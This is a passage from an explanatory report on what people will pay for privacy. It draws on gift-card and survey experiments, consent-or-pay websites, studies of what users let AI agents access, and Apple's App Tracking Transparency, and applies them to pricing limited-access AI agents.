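The top row measures willingness to accept and the bottom row measures willingness to pay, with $2 at stake in both. In a fifth group, 95.7% chose a $12 anonymous card over a $10 identified one, so confusion does not explain the results.

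To express the gap in money, Acquisti and colleagues assumed that everyone who chose anonymity valued it at exactly $2 and everyone else at nothing. On that assumption, anonymity was worth an average of $1.04 to people who already had it and 19 cents to people who had to buy it, a ratio of about 5.5. An earlier review of similar experiments with ordinary goods found an average ratio of 2.9.

The gap is even wider in surveys. For *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, Winegar and Sunstein (2019) surveyed 2,416 Americans. The median person would pay $5 a month to keep their personal data private but would demand $80 a month, 16 times as much, to allow access to it. They warn that neither sum reliably measures how much privacy contributes to people's welfare, because people lack information and their judgements are biased.

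The $80 figure is especially doubtful because nobody in the survey had to turn down real money. Athey, Catalini and colleagues observed the actual choices of thousands of MIT students who received a digital wallet (*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, 2026; first version 2017). Many who said they cared about privacy gave up data for small incentives or a little convenience. Small incentives also sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. A user who lets an agent read messages from friends likewise gives up some of those friends' privacy.

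The mall experiment is the better guide to how a company should sell a limited-access agent. If its proportions carried over, 521 of every 1,000 customers would keep a protection that came as standard rather than give it up for $2, but only 97 would pay $2 to add it. A seller who includes the protection has to recover its cost from all customers, but reaches people who would not have bought it separately. The numbers may not transfer to agents, because giving up the protection also gets the user a more useful agent.

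A dislike of swapping can't fully explain the result, because it would have led people to keep either card at about the same rate. Instead, 90.3% kept the $12 card and only 52.1% kept the $10 card. Starting with privacy made people more attached to it, but they still cared about money.

A follow-up survey suggests that a privacy upgrade could still support a small business. Acquisti and colleagues asked 240 people in hospital cafeterias to imagine a similar choice, and varied the amounts. Among those who started with the anonymous card, 60% said they would keep it whether the other card was worth $2 more or $4 more. Across the whole survey, the most common valuations were either below 25 cents or above $11. The choices were hypothetical, but if real customers resembled these people, halving the price of a private agent would attract few new buyers, and the seller would do better to charge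 the committed ones more.

### Accept tracking or pay

European websites have given far more people the same choice. Under *consent-or-pay*, also called pay-or-okay, a visitor must either accept tracking for targeted advertising or pay for access without it. Bruegel (2026), an economics think tank in Brussels, says that the default under a right to privacy is that data is not shared without informed consent. In law, then, Europeans start with the equivalent of the anonymous card, but consent-or-pay treats them as if they held the identified card and charges them to switch.

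Hardly anyone pays for privacy when websites ask them to consent to tracking or pay. noyb's *Pay or Okay Report* (2025) cites industry papers in which 99% to 99.9% of visitors consented. It contrasts this with studies in which only 0.16% to 7% of participants expressed some acceptance of advertising or tracking. noyb, a campaign group that brings legal complaints against consent-or-pay systems, argues that a system is manipulative if its consent rates do not match people's true wishes.

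The gap can also arise when readers are neither deceived nor indifferent. A reader who would pay €1 a month to avoid tracking will consent if the fee is €5. Taken at face value, noyb's figures suggest that more than nine in ten visitors would prefer not to be tracked, but not enough to pay the fee and go through the trouble of paying it. The benefit of paying is also small, because a subscription to one newspaper doesn't stop tracking on other sites.

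To separate dislike of tracking from dislike of paying, a study needs to offer a way to avoid both. noyb commissioned such a study, and its announcement, *‘Pay or Okay’ study* (2025), says that users prefer a "third option" without tracking. This fits the cinema experiment, in which most buyers chose the less intrusive seller once it cost no more. But noyb had a strong interest in the outcome and published the result in December 2025, while European regulators were preparing guidelines on consent-or-pay. A preference for a free option also doesn't show that websites can afford to provide one.

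noyb's earlier report argues that newspapers could. It estimates that automatically traded advertising brings the press only 5% of its revenue on average, and that consent-or-pay adds just 0.82% to its income. Even if that is right, it would not apply to a company that lives on targeted advertising. The French privacy regulator's survey, described in CNIL's *Are we ready to pay for online services without targeted advertising?*, gives some support to the view that readers would not make up the difference. Of the options offered to 2,082 people in December 2024, a paid subscription was not the favourite, though answers varied greatly from one service to another.

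Meta brought consent-or-pay to Facebook and Instagram in Europe in November 2023. The ad-free version initially cost €9.99 a month on the web, about twice what the median American in Winegar and Sunstein's survey would pay for privacy. Consent rates of 99% or more for consent-or-pay systems in general suggest that few people would subscribe, but those rates are not specific to Meta.

Regulators have since objected to consent-or-pay offers. In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, issued a non-binding opinion that large platforms could not in most cases obtain valid consent by offering only a choice between tracking and a fee. A year later the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms. Bruegel cites a December 2025 news report that Meta would change its offer in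 January 2026 to let users choose to share less data and see less personalised advertising without paying.

Austria's Federal Administrative Court upheld a decision against a smaller publisher, the newspaper Der Standard, according to Newswav's *Austrian newspaper’s pay or consent model violates EU privacy rules*. Readers of the free version had to accept all tracking at once, although the law required separate consent for separate uses. Der Standard replied that it could not sell its advertising without the tracking and statistics.

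These decisions matter for agents because a company could easily copy the model by giving away a broad-access agent and charging for a limited one. Experience so far suggests that nearly everyone would take the free one, including people who would have chosen the limited agent at the same price. A rule requiring a limited version at no extra charge would set p to zero. The company would then have to find the money elsewhere, and the rule would give users no reason to accept an agent that did less for them.

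### Do people care about privacy?

The *privacy paradox* is the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do about it. One explanation is that people care little about privacy but can say otherwise in a survey without giving anything up. This fits the Berlin students, 95% of whom said they were interested in protecting their personal information, though nearly all those who could save €1 by revealing their income did so. Another explanation is that people care but cannot judge the risk. They don't know where their data will go, and they have to weigh a discount today against a harm that may never happen or that they may never trace to its source.

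Showing people the consequences plainly should change their choices little if they are indifferent to privacy, but a good deal if the problem is that they cannot see what they are giving up.

Svirsky tested this with real Facebook profiles. In the version of the experiment described in the abstract, participants could earn an extra 50 cents by sharing their profile with the person running the survey. When participants saw this trade-off stated directly, 67% refused the money. Others had to click to find out whether keeping their profile private would cost them 50 cents or nothing. Of these, 56% never clicked, and the share who appeared to value privacy fell to 40%.

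Many participants seem to have preferred not to know what they were giving up, which let them take the bonus with a clearer conscience. People who didn't care about privacy would have taken the money in both cases. Reluctance to click doesn't seem to explain the result either, because *Privacy and Information Avoidance* (Svirsky, 2022) reports that people did not behave this way when choosing between two sums of money.

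In 2018 the press revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on Facebook users through a personality survey. Svirsky (2018) repeated the experiment at the height of the coverage. When the trade-off was shown upfront, 64% of people chose privacy, about the same as before. But when people had to click to see it, more of them clicked than before, and 58% now chose privacy. The news apparently made people more willing to look at the trade-off without changing their preferences.

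Ignorance also affects the price people put on their data. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* describes an experiment in which people could sell the results of a personality test that identified them. When the offer emphasised that the buyer could profit by reselling the data, fewer people sold, and those who did demanded more. Wider exposure of the data did not explain the change, so people seem to have objected to the resale itself, which they had not been considering when they set their original price.

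Some evidence points the other way. The MIT students were no less likely to act against their stated preferences when given more information about the trade-offs, and Athey and colleagues conclude that rules based on "notice and choice" are unlikely to work. They also found that reassuring but irrelevant information made people more willing to give up data, and that the random order in which the wallets appeared affected which one students adopted. A broad-access agent could benefit from both effects if its sign-up page listed it first and mentioned a security feature unrelated to how much it could read.

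The experiments are evidence against the claim that most people are indifferent to privacy, though a substantial minority are. A third of Svirsky's participants took 50 cents for their profile even when they were shown the trade-off directly. The experiments also suggest that information alone won't fix the market. Green boxes beside a price worked in Pittsburgh, but a fuller explanation did little at MIT, and over half of Svirsky's participants avoided information that was one click away. If a developer puts an agent's access list behind a "learn more" link, many customers will probably not click it, including some who would have refused the access had they seen the list next to the price.

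## AI assistants: what users say they would pay and what they let agents see

An AI assistant may have years of a user's conversations, and an agent may also have access to their inbox and bank account, whereas buying batteries or a cinema ticket online reveals a few facts. Prices from the shopping experiments may therefore not apply to agents. Several recent papers study AI users directly, either by putting a price on privacy features or by observing what people let a simulated agent see.

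### What users would pay for a more private assistant

For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Zou, who works at the company Profound, recruited them through Prolific, an online panel whose members are paid to take surveys, and weighted their answers so that the sample matched American AI users in age and education.

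Each participant made six choices between two invented subscription plans, and could turn both down. The plans varied at random in monthly price, whether human reviewers read the conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Each choice came with a task that the participant already used AI for, so only some choices concerned sensitive matters.

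Zou analysed the choices with a *conditional logit*, a statistical model that gives each plan a score:

score = β₁ × (human review) + β₂ × (training) + β₃ × (sponsored answers) + β₄ × (monthly price)

Each of the first three terms counts as 1 if the plan has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. The share of people predicted to choose a plan rises with its score relative to its rival's, but never reaches 100%, because people also have reasons that the researcher cannot observe. The β values are the ones that best fit the choices people made. Dividing a feature's β by the β for price gives the feature's value in dollars a month, as in Savage and Waldman's study of apps.

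| Protection | Value per month | Increase in the chance of being chosen | Main reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | 11.6 points | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 6.7 points | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 3.1 points | 16% |

Price was the main reason for the remaining 38% of choices.

Users thus cared almost four times as much about people reading their conversations as about their use in training a model, although Zou points out that public debate concentrates on training. Participants valued avoiding human review at $9.45 for tasks they did not consider sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. A limited-access agent would probably find buyers more easily for medical or financial tasks than for tasks such as finding recipes.

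Few companies offer the protection that users ranked first. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that only 6 of 30 AI products let users opt out of human review.

As with the app interviews, the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts, because no money changed hands. By definition, half of these people would still take the plan without human review at a premium of $11.20, and by Zou's figures about 61% would take it at equal prices. A premium of $134 a year would therefore reduce the private plan's market share by only 11 percentage points, whereas the Android developers who charged anything lost at least nine tenths of their audience. Only 18% of Zou's participants had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. The estimates also leave out every choice in which someone rejected both plans, sometimes perhaps because both were too expensive. If real customers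 were three times as sensitive to price, the $11.20 would shrink to $3.73 and the $2.97 to 99 cents.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much money there is to compete for. It surveyed 289 American adults on what they would pay for an agent to take over everyday tasks, and each person priced nine tasks. The median answer was $5 a month per task, and $3 for travel tasks. About 30% of the answers were zero. An assistant that handles many tasks could charge more, but someone who would pay $3 a month for an agent that handles travel is unlikely to pay another $11.20 to keep reviewers out of it.

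Wheeler and colleagues also found that people with greater privacy concerns were just as willing to hand over tasks, once the analysis controlled for other factors such as trust in the agent. That may understate the role of privacy. If people distrust an agent because of what it might do with their data, controlling for trust removes part of the effect of their privacy concerns.

Zou sees lack of information as the main obstacle. More than 80% of users were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but roughly 60% did not know whether their own assistant trained on those conversations. Users who knew used more privacy tools, such as temporary chats and history deletion. Knowing was associated with about twice as large an increase in tool use as an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. This is only a correlation, and people who want to protect themselves may be more likely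 to look up the policy.

### A known risk and an unknown one

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) paid 610 participants small sums that depended on their choices. In a simulated online shop, participants could take a standard basket of goods worth 20 coins (50 coins were worth a dollar) or let an AI system use three facts about them to put together a basket worth 35. The AI system might leak the facts to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would then charge the participant 30 coins more for a later purchase.

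Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. At 30%, the personalised basket was worth 35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins on average, compared with 20 for the standard basket. Even at 50%, the two were worth the same. A comparison group faced the same odds of the same loss, but as a random surcharge unrelated to their data.

| What could raise the later price | Used the AI, 30% chance | Used the AI, 10–50% chance |
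|---|---|---|
| A random surcharge | About 50% | 56% |
| A leak of the person's attitudes to risk, waiting and sharing | About 50% | 42% |
| A leak of gender, age and income | About 50% | 34% |

A possible leak put people off no more than a possible surcharge when they knew the odds, but it deterred many of them when they didn't. A general dislike of uncertainty cannot explain this, because unknown odds did not deter people who faced the surcharge. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people who don't know the odds of a leak assume the worst, so the personalised basket seems hardly better than the standard one and even a mild dislike of leaks is enough to make them refuse it.

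Buyers of a broad-access agent resemble the people in the right-hand column, since nobody can tell them how likely the agent is to expose their inbox this year. That should help a limited-access rival. But these results also suggest that the maker of a broad-access agent could win back some nervous customers by publishing a believable incident rate, without reducing the agent's access.

### Why a guarantee may be worth more than a smaller risk

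Participants then bid up to 30 coins for a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round. The computer drew a random price from the same range, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. As in the app-testing auction, people had nothing to gain by misstating what the label was worth to them.

The label was worth at most 15 coins, because anyone could avoid a leak by giving up 15 coins and taking the standard basket. Erlei and colleagues expected people who had used the AI to bid less than those who had refused it, since users had already accepted the risk. But users bid 17.7 coins on average and non-users 13.6. Users who knew the risk was 30% bid an average of 17.3 coins, nearly twice their expected loss of 9 coins.

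A guarantee is easier to value than a reduction in risk. In the earlier flight-booking example, the limited agent lowered the yearly chance of a loss from 2% to 0.5%. To value that, a buyer has to believe both numbers, and some risk remains. With a guarantee, the buyer only has to believe the promise. A guarantee also spares people the feeling of betrayal, which participants associated much more with a leak than with a surcharge. Erlei and colleagues add that the losses in their experiment were immediate and easy to calculate, and that the label was perfectly reliable, which few real labels are. They did not offer a label that only reduced the risk, so nobody knows how much less participants would have paid for one.

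There are two reasons to doubt the size of the bids. The maximum sensible bid, 15 coins, was also the middle of the permitted range, so random bids would have averaged about the same. Participants also bid roughly as much to avoid a surcharge as to avoid a leak, which suggests that they were paying for certainty more than for privacy. However, people who learned that their data had leaked raised their bids by about three or four coins, while those who learned that they had to pay the surcharge did not.

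The seller of a limited-access agent can offer this kind of guarantee only for what the agent cannot reach. An agent with no connection to the inbox cannot leak its contents, but it may still book the wrong flight. The seller would therefore probably do better to promise that the agent "cannot read your messages" than to promise fewer incidents overall.

Such a promise could also attract people who would otherwise use no agent. In the second round, 80% of those who had bought the label used the AI, compared with 43% of those who had not. The promise probably accounts for some of this difference, because luck helped decide who got the label, though people keener to use the AI presumably also bid more.

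### What people let an agent see

People will pay for limited access only if they notice when an agent asks for too much. Wu and colleagues tested whether people notice by having 205 Americans train an imaginary personal assistant. The participants saw 20 requests, such as planning a trip or preparing a tax return, and decided for each piece of data whether to always share it, share it once, refuse once or never share it. In five of the requests, the assistant asked for data that the task did not need. The researchers had made participants more wary by asking about their privacy concerns beforehand, and every request came with a warning that the assistant might ask for too much.

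Even so, 97% of participants shared data that a task did not require. They shared such data 78.2% of the time when they mistakenly thought it was necessary and 37.6% of the time when they correctly judged it unnecessary. Most participants (91%) also withheld at least one thing that a task needed.

Participants made these choices with some care, choosing "always share" for 56% of entertainment data but only 22% of financial data. For travel, they chose it for 44% of requests involving the calendar, 34% of those involving email and 18% of those involving cloud storage, where the assistant looked for passport scans and visas. They seem to have considered whether data was sensitive more than whether the task needed it, so they often refused to share a passport number that a booking required but shared harmless-looking details that it didn't.

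A developer therefore cannot limit an agent's access simply by letting users choose its permissions. Wu and colleagues also trained a model to predict each person's decisions, and it was right 85.1% of the time. Such a model could remove many permission prompts, but it learns what people would allow, including the data they share needlessly.

Participants were more careful when the assistant mistakenly asked for more than it needed. The share who chose "always share" at least once was 82.8% when the assistant asked only for what it needed, and 74.4% when it asked for too much. Part of that drop may arise because only a quarter of the requests asked for too much, which left fewer chances to choose "always share". But the share who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68% to 78.8%, and fewer chances would have lowered that number. Visible mistakes by broad-access agents could therefore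 send some customers to a rival that takes less access, though most participants still gave blanket permission to at least one excessive request.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) came closer to offering people a limited-access agent. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, and another only those that an AI reviewer had flagged. The remaining 35 people first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information.

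A rule of "never" for private information would have limited the agent's access without hindering any task. Ten of the 35 people in the rule-setting group chose it, two chose "allow" and 23 chose "ask". When the agent later asked those 23 for permission to read private messages, which no task required, 17 (74%) agreed. In the other groups, 35% and 43% agreed to the same request. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later than the other participants, so the groups may differ in other ways.

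Ten of the 35 participants, about 29%, chose a firm limit on private data when it was free and they had to decide in advance. With so few participants, the share among people in general could be from about 16% to 45%. Most of the others wanted to keep their options open, and an agent that always asks first lets them do that while keeping all its access.

### An assistant that reads email

Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Concerns and Willingness to Adopt AI Products*, studied a product much like the AI agents in this report. In April 2024 they described Smart-Scan, an invented app that reads its user's email to help write better messages, to 1,734 people in the United States and Europe. They randomly varied whether the app was on by default, how much they told participants about the risks to themselves and their contacts, and whether the data would be stored in the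 European Union, the United States or Hong Kong.

The default setting changed people's willingness to use the app by about 2 percentage points and the fuller warning by about 3, but either difference could easily be due to chance. Storing the data in the EU instead of Hong Kong raised willingness by 8 to 11 points. *Privacy concerns and willingness to adopt AI products* (Gutmann, Brandimarte and colleagues, 2025), the working paper on the same experiment, attributes the increase to stricter privacy rules. Participants may also have distrusted Hong Kong for other reasons, such as fear of the Chinese government.

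The result for defaults is weak evidence about real products, because everyone in the survey had to answer and nobody could leave a setting alone. The weak response to the warning is more informative, because it fits the MIT finding that explanations did little to change what students shared. But the data cannot rule out that the warning put off as many as 8 in every 100 people.

### How to measure the price of limited access

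None of these studies measures what users would pay for limited access. Zou's comes closest, because it values restrictions on an AI assistant in dollars a month. But the assistants in all of Zou's plans received the same conversations, and the plans differed only in what happened afterwards. Smart-Scan needed access to an inbox, but participants weren't offered a version with less access or asked to consider a price.

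An experiment could directly measure how much people value limited access by selling them agents that take more access and agents that take less. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes a suitable method. Participants talked to four AI assistants, then bid for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers picked one assistant at random, and anyone who had bid at least what it cost to provide could subscribe at that price. People therefore did best by bidding what each subscription was worth to them.

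Researchers could apply this to two booking agents built on the same model. One would have only a reservation tool and a payment token for a single purchase, while the other could also use the inbox, calendar and contacts. Participants would use both for their own trips and then bid for each. The limited agent's bid minus the broad agent's bid equals b − u − f from the buyer's condition, the highest premium that person would pay for limited access. Someone who bids $4 for the limited agent and $5 for the broad one would choose the limited one only if it were more than a dollar cheaper.

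Adding another agent would show how much of that difference comes from privacy. This agent would have access to the inbox, calendar and contacts but never use them, so it would book flights as well as the limited agent, with no more interruptions. Any gap between the bids for the two would measure b alone. The researchers could show the list of each agent's access next to its price for half the participants and put it behind a link for the rest, to see how much of b disappears when buyers have to click to see the list. They could also give some people the limited agent and others the broad one, then offer each group a paid switch, as in the gift-card experiment in the Pittsburgh mall.

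## Apple's tracking prompt: what happens when a platform changes the default

In the cases so far, people who wanted more privacy had to find the right product and often pay extra for it. In April 2021, Apple's *App Tracking Transparency* rules (ATT) began requiring almost every iPhone and iPad app to get users' permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Because the limit was mandatory, no developer lost ground to rivals by accepting it.

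### From a hidden setting to a question

Apple gives each device a random advertising number, the IDFA. If a game and a shopping app can both read this number, advertisers can work out that the same person uses both. Before the change, any app could read it unless the user had found and turned on a setting called "Limit Ad Tracking". Since then, Apple has withheld the number until the app shows a standard permission request and the user taps "Allow". Users can refuse one app at a time or turn off all such requests in the phone's settings. Children never see the request, and apps cannot get their number.

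Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, measured the effect with records from a platform that buys advertising space in apps. The records covered about 30 billion ad views a day. For the United States, they show where apps lost the ability to track. Each percentage applies to the group that remains after the row above:

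| Share of ad views on Apple devices | April 1, 2021 | March 31, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| User is an adult | 93% | 93% |
| User has not blocked tracking in the phone's settings | 79% | 54% |
| App asked for permission | Not required | 93% |
| User allowed tracking | Not required | 36% |
| **Trackable share of all ad views** | **74%** | **17%** |

On Android, where the rules stayed the same, the trackable share was about 94% on both dates, so a general change in attitudes cannot explain the drop. The drop was smaller in most of the 18 other countries Kraft and colleagues studied, but substantial in all of them.

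### Why published opt-in rates differ

App marketers usually quote a much higher figure than 17%. *Mobile app trends* (2026), from the advertising-measurement firm Adjust, puts the average opt-in rate at 38% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 35% a year earlier. That rate excludes users who have turned tracking requests off. Excluding such users from the American data gives a similar rate, 36%.

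In *Redefining ATT opt-in measurement*, Rosenfelder gives both kinds of rate for AppsFlyer, another measurement firm. Of the users who see the message, 40% allow tracking. Of all users, including those who never see it, 30% do. The three sources therefore give similar rates for people who see the message. They differ on the share who never see it, which is a quarter of users in AppsFlyer's figures and more than half of ad views in the American data. Counting ad views gives more weight to people who use their phones a lot, which may explain some of the gap.

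The opt-in rate Adjust measures rose from 16% in May 2021 to 25% in its 2022 report, according to IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*. Apps may have learned when to ask. Rosenfelder reports a rate of 45% when the prompt appears after people have started using an app, and 36% when it appears immediately. But the rate can also rise without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 40 of 100 users allow tracking and 60 refuse. If 20 of the refusers turn off requests altogether, they drop out of the count and the rate becomes 40 out of 80, or 50%. Consistent with this, Kraft and colleagues found that where more people had blocked requests, a larger share of the rest agreed.

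Opt-in rates also vary by type of app and by country. Adjust's *ATT opt-in rates* (2025) reports 50% for sports games and 14% for education apps, and 50% in Brazil and 27% in Australia.

### How large the effect was

The drop was large even compared with the effects found in research on defaults. *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (Johnson, Bellman and Lohse, 2002) describes an online survey that asked participants whether they wanted notices about more health surveys. 48% signed up when they had to tick a box to receive the notices, and 96% ended up on the list when they had to tick a box to avoid them.

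A 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, roughly enough to raise an option's share from 50% to 75%. Results varied widely, and in two studies the default made people less likely to choose the preset option. On the same scale, the difference in the survey experiment is about 1.8 standard deviations, and the fall in tracking from 74% to 17% is about 1.6.

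But Apple did more than switch a default. People can keep a default by doing nothing, but iPhone users who saw the message had to tap one of two buttons, so their refusals were decisions. Inertia mattered more before 2021, because tracking then continued unless people looked for a setting to stop it.

Most people who see Apple's tracking prompt on the iPhone refuse tracking, which takes one tap. On consent-or-pay websites, where visitors have to pay to refuse, 99% or more accept.

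Apple's wording also pushed people towards refusing. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed 11,000 American and British adults either the message Apple requires in other companies' apps or the one it uses for its own personalised ads. The message for other companies lowered the opt-in rate by 12.4 percentage points. That is a large effect for wording, but it can't explain most of the change. Adding 12.4 points to the 36% in the American data would only raise the trackable share of ad views from 17% to about 23%.

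### Who lost money

Free apps lost revenue because advertisers pay more to reach people they can track. In the United States, Kraft and colleagues found that a trackable ad view cost 51% more than an untrackable one. If an untrackable view costs 1, the average prices are:

before ATT: 0.74 × 1.51 + 0.26 × 1 = 1.38

after ATT: 0.17 × 1.51 + 0.83 × 1 = 1.09

The average price of an ad view thus fell by 21%. Across all 19 countries, the average fall was about 15%. The calculation assumes that the price gap the researchers measured in February 2022 was the same before the change. Koschella also runs Kayzen, an advertising-technology company with an interest in the subject. Other estimates of what tracking is worth vary widely. *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* (2023) finds that an ad in the European Union brings in 18% to 23% less without tracking, compared with 34% less by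 the American figures. Kraft and colleagues cite earlier studies of web advertising whose estimates range from 4% to 52%.

Online shops that relied on targeted ads to find customers lost sales. In *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, Aridor, Che and colleagues (2025) studied sellers that advertised through Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In a working-paper version, they reported that people became 37% less likely to click on the Meta ads that ATT affected most. Sellers moved some of their spending to Google, but those that had depended heavily on Meta still lost 8% to 40% of their revenue relative to those that had not, depending on the estimation method. Smaller sellers bore most of the loss.

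These losses are relative to less dependent sellers, so they overstate the harm to online shopping as a whole if some customers switched to those sellers. Each sale that moved counts twice in the comparison, as a loss for one seller and a gain for the other.

The supply of apps held up better. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) tracked every app in Apple's and Google's stores over 18 months. Developers released about 16% fewer new apps on Apple's store than expected from the trend on Google's, but most of the shortfall came from a sharp drop right after the change, and releases recovered within weeks. Developers of existing apps used slightly less software for showing ads and slightly more for taking payments. However, the study had no data on developers' profits, and a developer can keep an app in the store at little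 cost even if it earns less.

Few developers responded by charging users. Kesler's *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization* compared apps on the two stores before and after the change. The latest version of the study found that ATT raised the share of apps with an upfront price by 0.071 percentage points and the share offering in-app purchases by 0.104 points, according to PPC Land's *Apple ATT shifted 0.07% of apps to paid downloads, four-year study finds*. Each share rose by less than 1% of its previous level. If charging still drives away as many users as it did on Android in 2012, a developer would rather accept a 21% fall in ad prices than start charging.

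### Apps that already tracked less

There is no good evidence that apps that had never tracked their users gained users after the change, though their developers might have expected to benefit because they had no tracking revenue to lose. Cheyre and colleagues found that apps released after the change attracted more ratings in their first month than earlier new apps had, and were more likely to reach the top charts. But new apps do not necessarily track less than old ones, and their developers may simply have designed them with the new rules in mind.

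Apps that don't track may gain little from Apple's prompt. The message appears only after someone has installed an app, too late to steer them to another. An app that doesn't track shows no message, so its users may never notice the difference. The rule also made restraint less distinctive, because people who cared about tracking could now refuse it and keep the app they already used. Android's controls for withdrawing individual permissions had a similar effect.

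ATT reduced the disadvantage for developers who gave up tracking. Based on Kraft and colleagues' American figures, an app that gave up tracking alone before ATT would have lost about 27% of its ad revenue while its rivals lost nothing, because its average price would have fallen from 1.38 to 1. After ATT, its rivals' average price was 1.09, so giving up tracking put it only 8% behind them.

### The objection that Apple served itself

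Apple also sells advertising, and the rules hardly affected that business. Under ATT, tracking means combining data from different companies. Apple targets its ads with data from its own store, accounts and devices, so it doesn't have to show the ATT prompt for them.

Competition authorities in several European countries investigated, and most objected to the way Apple had designed the rules rather than to their purpose:

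- France fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. Autorité de la concurrence's *Targeted advertising* explains that Apple's message did not satisfy French privacy law, so apps had to ask for consent again in a message of their own. Users could refuse tracking once but had to agree twice. Small publishers suffered most because they had little customer data of their own to fall back on.
- Italy fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) found that Apple could have protected users equally well by letting developers obtain consent in a single step.
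- Germany closed its case in August 2026 without a fine or a finding that Apple had broken the law. In its preliminary assessment, the Bundeskartellamt (2025) had objected that other companies' apps might show up to four consent messages while Apple's showed at most two, and that the wording favoured Apple.
- Poland made similar commitments by Apple binding in October 2026. Apple will use neutral notices for its own and other companies' apps and appoint a liaison officer for complaints, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *UOKiK intervenes in Apple’s App Tracking Transparency policy* (2026).

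According to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026), the German settlement requires Apple to remove a warning hand symbol and the word "tracking" from the message. The settlement also gives developers up to 4,000 characters, instead of a sentence or two, to explain why they want the data, and lets them combine the two requests for consent. Apple has until around the middle of December 2026 to make the changes. The settlement binds Apple only in Germany, but the changes will reach almost all EU countries, according to Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*.

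Apple rejects the accusation. In November 2025 it blamed the "data tracking industry" for opposing its efforts and warned that "intense pressure" could force it to withdraw the feature in Europe, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Polish Antitrust Probe Over App Tracking Transparency* (2025). When it settled in Germany, it maintained that the existing message was clear and effective and said that German privacy regulators agreed. PPC Land reports that those regulators view ATT favourably but don't consider it necessary under privacy law. A study commissioned by Apple concluded that the company had not benefited significantly, according to MacRumors' *Apple-Commissioned Report Says App Tracking Transparency Hasn't Significantly Benefitted Company* (2022).

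The economic evidence partly supports the objection. Apple often takes a commission when users pay for apps but generally gets no share of the ads inside them, so it stood to gain if developers switched from ads to payments. Kesler's figures suggest that few did. The sellers in Aridor and colleagues' study moved their advertising from Meta to Google, so much of the immediate gain may have gone to Google. The evidence of unequal treatment is stronger. Baviskar and colleagues' experiment shows that the difference in wording alone could substantially reduce the consent Apple's competitors receive.

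### What a shared limit could do for agents

An operating system or browser could apply the same method to AI agents. Suppose a phone blocks every agent from reading messages until the user allows it for a particular task. If every agent starts without access to messages, an agent designed to work without them no longer looks worse than its rivals, so u in the buyer's condition falls. As with app advertising, some of the handicap remains, because some users will grant a rival the extra access and get more out of it.

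Users would probably refuse agents less often than they refuse trackers. A game still works when tracking is blocked, but an assistant that can't read the inbox may be unable to find a hotel confirmation. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, nearly everyone shared some data that the task didn't need, despite warnings. So a platform's limit is most likely to last for access that few tasks require. A flight-booking agent could start without any messages and ask for one confirmation email if it needs it. If the phone instead requested access to the whole inbox at the start of every job, many people would agree just to get the job started.

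The platform would also have to close other routes to the same data. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), a study of 1,759 British apps cited by Kraft and colleagues, found that after ATT many apps could still collect enough information about a device to recognise it. This method is called *fingerprinting*, and Apple prohibits it. Similarly, an agent that can't open the mail app but can see the whole screen could still read any email displayed there.

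A platform that sells its own agent has the strongest motive to restrict agents when the restriction falls mainly on its rivals. If its own agent could still read the user's messages as part of the operating system, the restriction would make that agent the most capable one on the device. Users would be safer from outside agents, but many would end up using the platform's agent, which has broad access.

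A phone company that limits outside agents' access might accept the same limit for its own agent if it earns most of its money from devices and a reputation for privacy helps sell them, or if it has to pay when an agent causes a loss. It has less reason to do so if its income depends on what its agent learns about users, or if people choose its phones for the outside agents that run on them. Laws that open phones to rival agents could also restrict what the company may block.

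The European cases suggest how a regulator might judge such a rule. Andreas Mundt, head of the German authority, said Apple may protect users more than the law requires, but its extra rules must not favor its own products over competitors'. For agents, that would mean the platform's own assistant must ask for inbox access in the same words as competing agents, and go without it if the user refuses.

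## Private search engines: DuckDuckGo and Neeva against Google's default

A company that doesn't control the phone or browser has to win customers from a product that is already installed. Private search engines have tried for years to win users from Google, which handles about 90% of the world's web searches and pays about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and phones.

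### Advertising or a subscription

DuckDuckGo, launched in 2008, doesn't keep a history of each person's searches. It is free and earns most of its revenue from advertising, as DuckDuckGo's *Private ads on our search engine* explains. The ads depend on the results page rather than a profile of the user, so someone who searches for cars sees ads for cars. The company also sells a subscription that includes a VPN and access to AI models.

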